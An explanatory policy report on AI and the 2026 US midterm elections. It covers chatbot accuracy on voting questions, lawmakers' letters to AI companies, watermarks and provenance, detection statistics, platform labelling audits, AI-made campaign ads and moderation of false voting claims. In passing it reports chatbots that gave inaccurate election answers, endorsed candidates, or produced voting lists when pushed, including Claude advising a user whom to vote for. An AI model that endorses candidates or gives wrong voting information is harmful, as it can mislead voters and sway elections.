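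OpenAI added Democracy Works data to ChatGPT's answers, with links to official sources. It promised this for the fall in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and confirmed in an October 20 update that it was live in the United States across languages. By then, voter registration had closed in states such as Texas and Ohio. OpenAI also arranged for live vote counts from the Associated Press so that ChatGPT's election-night results would not have to be pieced together from web pages. The statement gives no error rate for voting answers.

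Google promised on its elections page to link directly to official resources. Bernard found in June that Google's default search still withheld AI answers on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's separate AI Mode gave them. Google had announced in late 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot Bard, Gemini's predecessor, would answer, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Google removed a safeguard when it dropped that restriction from Gemini, but the change probably didn't hurt voters, given how well Gemini did in ISD's English-language test.

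Perplexity looks more like a case of backsliding. It opened an election hub in 2024 with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, but Bernard found the hub inactive in June 2026. Bernard also cited a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Microsoft described partnerships in 2023 to bring reliable election sources into its search engine Bing, but still had no updated plan in June 2026.

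Claude did poorly in both ISD's and IFPG's tests, even though Anthropic had published a more detailed plan than most of its rivals. ISD's June test may have come too early to reflect Anthropic's work with Democracy Works, but IFPG's October sample was late enough to reflect it.

### The Lawler and Gottheimer letters

Representatives Mike Lawler (R-NY) and Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X Corp. on May 13, 2026. They worried about wrong answers on voting, but most of their questions concerned political neutrality. They argued that when one system answers tens of millions of people, "a small bias in either direction can shape voter perception" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). They also feared that campaigns and advocacy groups could sway answers by flooding Reddit, Wikipedia and similar sites with their own material.

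They asked for written answers within 30 days to six questions:

1. What data do you train on, and how do you judge its political reliability and balance?
2. How do you find and correct biased, inaccurate or partisan information about candidates before users see it?
3. Have you audited answers about candidates for federal office, and will you publish the method and findings before November?
4. What do you tell users when an answer concerns a candidate, and will you label such answers with sources and a level of confidence?
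5. What happens when a candidate reports a factual error, and how long does a correction take?
6. Will you promise in writing not to down-rank official campaign sites, congressional sites and other sources that candidates control?

The third and fifth questions request a published audit and a correction time, both of which outsiders could check. The sixth is harder to defend as a neutral request. Campaign sites are a good source for a candidate's promises, but a poor one for judging whether those promises make sense. Official congressional websites belong to sitting members, so protecting the sites' rank would favour incumbents such as Lawler and Gottheimer over challengers. The two congressmen were right, though, that AI answers rely little on campaigns' own pages, which made up 4.6 percent of all citations in IFPG's data.

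An accurate answer can still favour one side through what it includes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a liberal Democrat asked Claude for strategic voting options that might help stop a Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude gave her sources and then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a rival on the city council. This was arguably good service because she had told Claude her aims, but a company that promises neutrality may not want its product to recommend candidates at all. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots NPR tested produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed.

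Developers test for bias by comparing how a model treats opposing views. Anthropic reported scores of 95 and 96 percent for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on such a test. A model would score badly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model, as Bernard noted. Pressure for neutrality can therefore discourage the use of refusal as a safeguard. It can also make answers less accurate if people take "balance" to mean equal weight for both sides of a factual dispute. A chatbot that rejects a false claim about switched votes will look partisan to someone who believes it.

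None of the companies' replies appears to be public. The only known account of them is in a second letter, which Lawler and Gottheimer sent to four federal agencies on July 7 (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). They wrote that the companies had acknowledged their progress and the limits of voluntary safeguards against political bias and misinformation. From this they concluded that the problem needed "a more coordinated public response". Without the replies, it is impossible to tell whether the companies would agree or how fully each answered the six questions.

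The July letter went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Justice, the Federal Election Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. The lawmakers urged them to coordinate, to develop ways to monitor and reduce AI threats to the election, and to learn more about how companies test their models and look for political bias. The agencies are not publicly known to have replied.

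Both letters relied on a test from early 2024. In AI Democracy Projects (2024), election officials and AI researchers judged five models and rated over half the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Those models were long out of date by 2026, and States United's result from that winter would have given the lawmakers a much milder picture. The tests that followed in the summer and fall supported the lawmakers' concern about accuracy better than the evidence they cited. The evidence on neutrality remained thinner. In an article carried by Fortune (2025), Chara Podimata of MIT, who had worked on a large study of chatbots' election answers, called for researchers to repeat such work at every US election and to include how models adapt their answers to different users.

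## Labelling and removing deceptive AI content

Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which reaches one voter at a time, a fake video can reach millions. But it passes through several companies' products on the way, and each company has a chance to stop it or label it. For example, a week before an election, someone might use an AI tool to make a video in which a candidate for governor appears to drop out, then post it on one social network. Other users might then copy it to several more.

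### Safeguards in the tool

The tool's developer can try to prevent the video from being made. It can block requests that name a politician, check uploaded photographs for well-known faces and scan the result before the user receives it. A voice-cloning company can demand proof that the speaker consented. These limits work best for famous people, since a filter that recognises the president will probably miss a candidate for county clerk. Some models also run on the user's own computer, where the developer can't enforce the limits. Strict limits also hinder cartoonists and campaigns that want to animate their own candidate.

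Ahmed reported days before the midterms that AI products were still making election deepfakes, so the limits were incomplete at best. In March, Warner (2026) had asked toolmakers mostly for measures to mark AI content and help others recognise it, but not to refuse to depict candidates.

One such mark is a watermark, a signal in the content itself that software can detect. A visible watermark might be a logo in the corner. An invisible one consists of tiny changes to the picture or sound, spread across the file in a secret pattern. Software that has the pattern measures how closely a file matches it and reports a watermark if the match is too close to be chance. Because the signal is part of the picture or sound, it can remain when the file is copied from one site to another. Heavy compression or editing can weaken it, though, and one company's software usually can't detect another's watermark.

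To attach provenance data, the tool first writes a record, such as which company's generator made the video and on what day. It also computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the company's public key. If someone has altered the video without recording the change, the hashes won't match. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

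The signature protects the record against forgery but not loss. Platforms usually make a new, smaller copy of each upload, and this copy often omits the record. The Washington Post tested this by posting a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on eight platforms after confirming that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign of the video's origin, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

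Neither kind of mark helps if the maker of the fake withdrawal used a tool that adds none. A missing mark doesn't prove that a video is fake, because most genuine videos have none either. Provenance data is still of some use to candidates, who can sign their real footage so that journalists can confirm it is genuine.

### Safeguards on the platform

A platform can check for these marks when someone uploads the video. TikTok began using Content Credentials to label uploads in May 2024, according to Tubefilter (2024), a news site about online video. By 2026 it combined creators' own labels, C2PA data, its own invisible watermarks and its own detection models, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide from the video advertising company Billo. TikTok also adds its watermark to uploads that arrive with C2PA data, so the information can survive if the attached record disappears. According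 to Billo, TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion items by July 2026.

Detection software is for videos that arrive without a mark. Developers train it on many real and AI-made examples to recognize statistical traces that generators leave. It gives each video a score, and the platform decides how high a score triggers action. The software tends to do worse on compressed copies and on videos from generators it was not trained on. A genuine speech with one altered sentence is even harder to detect because nearly all of the file is authentic. Even AI companies have trouble detecting content made with their own products. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found detectors for six and fooled all but one.

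If the platform concludes that the video is artificial, it can add a label, but the label's wording and position matter a good deal. YouTube used to put most of its labels in places like the expanded video description, where few viewers look, though Tubefilter has since reported that the company is making them easier to read and applying them automatically. As with the New Hampshire robocall, an "AI-generated" label also leaves the main question unanswered. Here, that question is whether the candidate is still running, and a correction from the candidate or the election office answers it.

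User reports draw on knowledge that detection software lacks. A candidate, for example, knows at once that a fake video announcing their withdrawal is false. But supporters of either side can also report an accurate video because they dislike it, so somebody has to check each report, and the queue may be long in the last days of a campaign. Warner suggested separate reporting tools for public figures, which would shorten the wait for candidates but not for an impersonated poll worker.

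Removal is the strongest measure and does the most harm when the platform is wrong. The platform can block exact copies by comparing each new upload with a fingerprint of the removed file. Altered copies are harder to match, and the platform can't help block copies on other platforms unless the companies share fingerprints. People who saw a video before its removal may never learn that it was fake. The platform also has to decide quickly whether it is removing a fraud or a political joke.

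### The arithmetic of detection

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 1 percent of 1,000,000 videos were deceptive and a detector were right 95 percent of the time on both deceptive and harmless videos, it would correctly flag 9,500 deceptive videos and wrongly flag 49,500 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
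| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags are correct, or about 16 percent. Harmless videos outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5 percent of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A platform that removed everything flagged would take down about five harmless videos for every deceptive one. Having people review the flags instead, at two minutes each, would take nearly 2,000 hours. The election in the example is a week away, so finishing in time would require 49 reviewers working full-time.

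The platform could require a higher score before the detector flags a video. Suppose the detector then wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless videos but catches 70 percent of the deceptive ones. It would produce 7,000 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 88 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 3,000 deceptive videos instead of 500.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that software can recognise deception. Actual detectors look for signs of AI, and most AI-made videos aren't deceptive. If 200,000 of the million videos were AI-made, including all 10,000 deceptive ones, a flawless AI detector would flag all 200,000, and someone would still have to identify the 5 percent that were deceptive.

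Combining safeguards helps more than a slightly better detector would. If 20 percent of the videos users report are deceptive, rather than 1 percent, the original 95 percent detector would be correct in about 83 percent of its flags on those videos. Intact provenance data helps further, since a valid signature from a video generator leaves little doubt about where the file came from. A call to the candidate's office can resolve the remaining cases if the candidate answers truthfully.

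### Audits of platform labels

Indicator tested the labels twice. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent.

For the second, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labeling rate, at 67 percent. YouTube labeled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or 14 percent, even though its owner, Meta, made some of the tools used.

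Some of the failures came from companies using different formats. IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media, noted in its account of the March audit that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything OpenAI's models had made. But Instagram labeled some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta marks its images in a standard photo metadata field, which the other platforms evidently did not act on. This is fairly easy to fix because the information is already in the file.

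The audits were an easy test in that the images came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone making a serious election fake could choose a tool from a company that had made no such promise. But the audits were also a hard test, because a viral fake of a candidate attracts user reports and attention from journalists, and Indicator's posts presumably attracted neither.

### AI-made ads and fakes in the 2026 campaign

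The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of broadcast television, streaming television and online ads made at least partly with AI.

| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending to run them | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not reported |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 73% |

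The first two counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October count appears in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributed that total to Poynter, the fact-checking and journalism organisation. The total was more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024. Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 for 2024, so Poynter's figure may well be a later version of the same count.

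The money was spent on showing the ads, not on making them with AI, and the total includes an ad's whole budget even if AI supplied only one shot. This spending was a modest part of campaign spending. In the two weeks to October 11 alone, ads for Democratic and Republican Senate candidates cost $463 million, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

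Wesleyan's researchers call their count an underestimate because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI. They found ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers finds only ads that have them, so the true share of AI ads without one was probably above 73 percent. In September, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending, so the more expensive ads were less likely to disclose their use of AI.

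Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81 percent of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12 percent. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI, partly because the party's leaders support the industry. A strict rule on AI-made ads would therefore have restricted Republicans more than Democrats in 2026, whatever its purpose. All four signers of the October letter were Democrats.

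Many of the 220 ads probably deceived nobody. Some used AI instead of stock footage, for example to show a handshake. Such a shot misleads viewers only if they think it shows a real event that matters to the ad's argument. The New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), described a more questionable use, in which Republican ads showed opponents alongside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A realistic picture of two politicians together implies that they met, even if the political comparison is fair.

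Satire is harder to classify. An ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, opened with AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani introducing themselves in a sunny park. A voiceover later called Hochul "the political delusion pill", in the style of a parody drug commercial. Small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but the ad did not disclose its use of AI, although New York law requires it to. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). Most people who watched to the end must have realised that Hochul had not made the ad, but someone who saw only five seconds of it on a phone might not have.

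The most discussed example came from the Texas Senate race. An ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. Rogelberg quotes Talarico as responding, "They are lying about a candidate in this race." Politicians often give speeches about religion, so viewers had no easy way to tell which words were invented, though a defender could cite the cartoonish crayon and call the whole ad a caricature. An AI disclaimer would have helped only if it made clear that the words were invented as well as the pictures.

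Most voters seem to object to AI imitations of candidates, not just deceptive ones. Greenwood reported that in a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters found it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. 84 percent also objected to a campaign using an AI voice to imitate its own candidate, which needn't deceive anyone about the candidate's views.

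Rules on ad disclaimers would not have covered the false health stories about Senator Raphael Warnock in September, because he wasn't on the ballot in 2026 and the posts were not campaign ads. For posts like these, a platform needs a rule about false claims or a quick way for the person concerned to deny them.

### Did the companies "hugely fail"?

Warner's complaint, as Belmore reported it, overstated what the 2024 tech accord had promised, but it can also stand as a judgement of results.

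Warner has a good case on labels. The best platforms in the March audit missed a third of the AI content, and Instagram missed about six images in seven. The posts came from mainstream tools, two years after the companies announced that they would mark and label such material. "Hugely failed" seems fair for Instagram. It is too harsh for LinkedIn and Pinterest, and it doesn't reflect that the system worked every time for OpenAI's content on three platforms.

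The missing disclaimers on campaign ads are weaker evidence against the companies. The campaigns decided not to disclose, and Wesleyan's count includes broadcast television, where federal law bars stations from censoring a candidate's own ads. Technology companies are responsible for the ads that ran on their platforms, but the published totals don't list those ads separately.

Hardly anything is known about removal. No public audit appears to have tracked which real election fakes from the fall of 2026 each platform labeled, removed or left alone. Indicator's audits left out X, where Paxton posted the Talarico ad, and ended months before the election. YouTube's automatic labels may have improved labeling since then. If the companies had built the public database that Warner requested in March, outsiders could use it to check his accusation.

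### Effects on beliefs and votes

No study has yet shown whether AI-made content changed votes in the 2026 midterms. In September, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) described its effect on turnout as unclear. Warner conceded in March that two well-known fakes from 2024, the Biden robocall and a Russian smear of a vice-presidential candidate, had largely failed to have a meaningful effect on the elections, but he stressed that the technology had since improved.

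*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,750 participants, in which a representative sample of Americans saw invented political scandals in a simulated news feed. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but the same story was about as convincing when presented as a text headline or an audio recording. On this evidence, a fake video is dangerous for roughly the same reasons as any false report, and a platform that polices only AI content will miss other falsehoods that are equally convincing. However, the study's deepfakes predate the current generation of video tools, and more realistic ones might convince more people.

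A fake can also leave people unsure what is true. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The video deceived 16 percent of them, and 33 percent did not know what to believe. Those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Ridout had the same worry in 2026 and told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything.

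Changing a vote is much harder than changing a belief about one event. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on 34,000 people in 59 randomised experiments. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from chance. These were ordinary ads about famous candidates. A convincing fake about a little-known candidate, released too late for a reply, could have a larger effect. So could a fake that told people the wrong election day, because it wouldn't need to change anyone's opinion.

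Labels also have small effects, and some are unwelcome. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024). An AI label made readers rate both true and false headlines as less accurate. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Labelling all AI content therefore somewhat reduces the credibility of honest content as well as fakes.

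Labeling only some AI content may also make the rest look more authentic. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines that did not. AI labels could have the same effect on a platform that labels only a third of its AI content, but nobody seems to have tested this at the rates Indicator found.

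A deepfake may still influence viewers who notice its label and accept it. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), reports three fairly small experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The confession still influenced many people who had been warned, including some who believed the warning.

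Campaigns have a reason to avoid disclosure. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment with about 1,000 people, in which viewers thought less of the candidate who had run the labeled ad. A campaign may therefore lose a little support by disclosing even a harmless AI-generated handshake, and a rival can benefit from an undisclosed fabricated speech unless somebody catches it.

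## Enforcing rules against false voting claims on social media

To stop a typed post with a false election date from spreading, a platform needs a rule against the claim itself and a way to enforce that rule within hours.

Suppose that on Sunday, November 1, 2026, a Facebook user posts a photograph of a polling place with the words "Because of high turnout, surnames N to Z now vote on Wednesday." The election is on Tuesday, so anyone with those surnames who believes the post will miss it. On election night, another user posts that officials in the same county brought in 3,000 ballots after midnight to steal the race. A platform can check the Wednesday claim in a minute, but the ballot claim may take weeks to check, and some people will reject the answer.

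### How a platform handles the two posts

Enforcement starts with a written rule. Meta's *Misinformation*, its current policy, doesn't ban false statements in general, because nobody could list them all in advance. For voting, however, Meta does list what it removes. The list covers false information about the dates, places, times and methods of voting, about who can vote and whether a vote will count, and about whether a candidate is running, as well as false or unverified claims that immigration officers are at a polling place. The Wednesday post clearly breaks this rule, but the post about midnight ballots probably doesn't, because it doesn't give wrong voting instructions.

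The platform then has to find the post. Software can search text, including text inside pictures, for a wrong date near the word "vote", and it can look for copies of a post once a reviewer has confirmed that the post is false. Users and election offices report other posts. How well this works depends on the product. *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026) points out that a false claim spreads differently through a feed of recommended videos than through a private messaging service. Meta can track views of a public Facebook post, but WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so there it depends largely on users to report them.

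Reviewers can check the Wednesday post just by looking at the state's election website. A claim that a polling place has flooded is harder to check because websites may not mention it yet. Meta removes such a claim only if an election authority has verified that it is false, so its reviewers need to reach an official on a very busy day. Meta (2022) named the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two national associations of election officials among its partners. In its statement for the midterms, Meta (2026) mentions state and local officials but not the agency.

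Officials can't settle the claim about midnight ballots as easily, because they are the ones accused. They may have a good explanation, such as a van that arrived late from a drop-off site, but a reviewer would also want delivery records or accounts from observers from both parties.

Removal suits the Wednesday post because a label would leave the wrong date visible. The platform should also show local users the right date, since some may have seen the post before its removal. State and local officials have sent more than 1 billion notifications through Facebook's tool for this, Voting Alerts. Removing the post about the midnight ballots could hide a real irregularity. A label linking to the county's explanation would keep the claim open to scrutiny, and reducing the post's reach would allow time to investigate. If hardly anyone has seen the post, it may be best to leave it alone. Labels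 also become less effective when they appear everywhere, and users told Meta that it had overused them in 2020.

Appeals matter because even a simple rule produces mistakes. Georgia holds its runoffs on December 1, so software could wrongly flag a post telling Georgians to vote that day. The person who posted it needs an answer to an appeal before the runoff. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McSherry (2026) argued that moderation that is fair, fast and easy to appeal is impossible to perfect at scale, but that powerful platforms should still get reasonably close.

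Finally, platforms need to publish results. A count of removals is hard to interpret because it could rise because of better detection or more falsehoods. Figures on how many people saw each post before the platform acted, and how many appeals succeeded, would be more useful. Outsiders can also measure what a platform misses. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged random samples of 500 posts per platform in each of four European countries, weighted so that widely seen posts were more likely to be picked. A similar sample of American election posts would show whether the rules work.

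### What the platforms kept and dropped after 2020

The four largest platforms all had a rule against false voting information in 2020. Meta's has hardly changed. Twitter, which became X in 2023, let its policy lapse from March 2021 to August 2022, according to Public Knowledge, a technology policy group. The restored policy relied on labeling false posts and not recommending them, The Washington Times (2022) reported. YouTube and TikTok kept their rules at least into 2025, according to the company policies from that year compiled in States United's *Social Media Policies*. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a timeline from the University of Pittsburgh, records no repeal through January 2026.

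Claims that fraud decided an election had a very different history.

| Stolen-election claims | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Labels on posts; banned in ads | Labels if needed; ads about 2020 allowed from November | Posts allowed; ads could dispute past elections | Posts allowed, with community notes |
| YouTube | Removed from December 9 | Removed | Allowed since June 2023 | Allowed |
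| X | Labels and limits on sharing | No action on claims about 2020; labels on new claims | Mostly left to community notes | Mostly left to community notes |
| TikTok | Removal or reduced reach | Removal or reduced reach | Removal or reduced reach | Unchanged as of 2025 |

YouTube defended its reversal by arguing that removal could limit political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *YouTube Scraps 2020 US Election Misinformation Policy*. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press called this "dead wrong". YouTube had a stronger case in 2023 than in December 2020, when the result was still in dispute and the attack on the Capitol was a month away. But the same rule would have been useful in a new dispute, and rebuilding one during a crisis takes time. False voting claims were a current issue by late 2026. Political Wire's *The Election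 Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of The Atlantic, who wrote that Trump supporters were using X to look for examples of voter fraud. President Trump had offered $1 million for tips that led to a conviction.

Resources for enforcing the rules changed more than the rules on voting dates.

| Change from 2020 to 2026 | Meta | YouTube | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Ten US partners in 2020 and 2022; dropped in 2025, replaced by notes | Fact-check panels from 2020; extent in 2026 unknown | Notes since 2021 | Partners in 2020 and 2024; user-written "Footnotes" added in 2025 |
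| Election staff | Cut by 2023; 2026 number unknown | Cut by 2023; 2026 number unknown | Cut in 2022 and 2023; 2026 number unknown | Unknown |
| Data for researchers | Main tool closed in 2024; replacement for approved researchers only | Largely closed in 2022; program for approved academics since then | Free access to posts dropped in 2023; notes data still public | Largely closed in 2022; tool for approved academics since 2023 |

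Meta's 2022 and 2023 staff figures are hard to compare because they count different jobs. In 2022 Meta cited "hundreds of people" across more than 40 teams, while its *Our approach to elections*, from November 2023, gives about 40,000 people working on safety and security. Between the two statements, a Senate committee reported that Meta had laid off 80 percent of its election staff, according to Pitt Cyber's timeline. The 2026 statement gives no headcount, but Meta still runs an Election Operations Center that monitors its platforms in real time.

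Twitter, now X, dismissed 15 percent of its trust and safety staff days before the 2022 midterms, and in September 2023 it cut half of its election integrity team, including the team's leaders. According to a June 2023 Senate letter, layoffs at YouTube had left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

CrowdTangle, a research tool that Meta has since shut down, let journalists and academics see which public posts were spreading. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that only approved researchers would have access to its replacement. X, by contrast, took the unusual step of publishing its community notes, their ratings and the software that selects notes. Much of what is known about community notes comes from those files.

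*Tracking Social Media Platforms’ Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections* (Silva and Schwanke, 2024) describes how platforms generally moved from reacting to acting in advance, then back toward doing less. Its evidence comes mostly from company announcements and press reports, so it is better on rules than on enforcement, which can be weak even when a rule is strict. Wenn (2023), in *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation*, compared the four companies for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that most of the rules had survived since the 2022 midterms but enforcement was inconsistent.

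In an open letter in June 2026, Verified Voting and its fellow signers complained that several platforms had rolled back election programs over the previous year and a half. The letter relied on *Countdown to the Midterms* (2026), by Isabel Linzer and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology. In October, ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) reported that platforms had scaled back fact-checking and safety teams in favour of user-written and automated systems. ISD's researchers acknowledged that these systems can cover more posts, but considered them untested as the main safeguard in a fast-moving election.

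### Why Meta ended fact-checking in the United States

Under Meta's program, outside organisations picked viral posts and rated their accuracy. When they rated a post false, Facebook put a warning on it and showed it to fewer people, but did not remove it. Facebook (2020) reported putting warnings on more than 150 million pieces of content viewed in the United States before the 2020 election. Ten partner organisations could reach that number only because software applied each rating to copies of the post.

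The program had an exemption for politicians, as PolitiFact, one of its partners, pointed out in 2020. Checking also took time, and in August 2024 Meta stopped temporarily reducing a suspect post's reach while fact-checkers reviewed it.

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop working with outside fact-checkers (Huo, Bond and Allyn, 2025, *Meta says it will end fact checking*). The change applied to the United States and took effect that April. Zuckerberg argued that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these affected which posts they chose to check. He said that too much ordinary political debate had been given warnings and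 shown to fewer people.

Kaplan also cited mistaken removals. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and he estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. The company decided to limit automatic scanning to severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and to wait for user reports before acting on less serious ones. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less bad content as a result.

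The error rate is a serious argument for less automatic removal, but not against fact-checkers, because they removed nothing and Kaplan gave no error rate for their verdicts. The case against them rests on bias and distrust. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), by Cameron Martel and David Rand, provides some evidence on distrust. Across 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent on average, and by 12.9 percent even among people who had little trust in fact-checkers.

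Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributed Meta's decision partly to fear of retribution from Trump, who was about to return to office, but also acknowledged the company's frustration with high error rates. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, so the arguments about error and bias have to be judged on their merits.

The end of fact-checking mattered most for claims like the one about midnight ballots, which no removal rule covered. For the Wednesday post, the change to scanning could matter more. In 2020 Facebook promised to work to "proactively identify and remove" false voting information. In its 2026 statement, Meta promises to remove it "when we become aware of it", and Kaplan's list of severe violations does not mention elections. Meta may well still search for wrong voting dates through its operations center. If it relies on reports instead,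 more voters will see the post before Meta removes it, even though the rule has not changed.

### How a community note gets published

A community note usually links to a source. On Meta's platforms, the contributors who write and rate notes must be adults in the United States with an account older than six months. They can write notes on posts by politicians and Meta's own executives, including some people whose posts the fact-checkers could not review.

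A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X's method, which Meta adopted as its starting point, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) published it in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title. The software predicts each rating from five numbers that it estimates from past ratings:

predicted rating = *m* + *a* + *q* + (*v* × *w*)

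Here *m* is the average rating across the program, *a* is how generous this rater tends to be, and *q* is how helpful people find the note regardless of their views. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *v*, by the note's slant, *w*, and is positive if the two match. The software infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without data on party affiliation. In the published version, a note generally appears once *q* reaches 0.40.

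For example, suppose *m* is 0.3, *a* is 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Note A has a *q* of 0.45 and no slant, so both groups rate it 0.75. Note B has a *q* of 0.1 and a slant of 0.4, so one group rates it 0.8 and the other 0. If 95 of 100 raters come from the group that likes Note B, its plain average is 0.76, slightly above Note A's, but only Note A passes the threshold.

This protects users from partisan notes, but a correct note can also fail because one side refuses to accept it. A note on the Wednesday post should do well because Democrats and Republicans can both check the date, but a note on the midnight ballots may never appear, however good its evidence, because the raters are divided over the claim itself.

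### Accuracy, speed and reach

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some topics. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024), by Matthew Allen and colleagues, reviewers judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Notes about a county's ballots might be less accurate, because vaccpines have a large scientific literature to cite. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), by Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans found notes that explained the context more trustworthy than a bare misinformation flag.

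However, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent remained unpublished. Many of those were probably duplicates or bad notes, so the figure doesn't show that the system wrongly rejected them. The delay is more worrying. Notes published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear, though some very late notes probably inflate the average.

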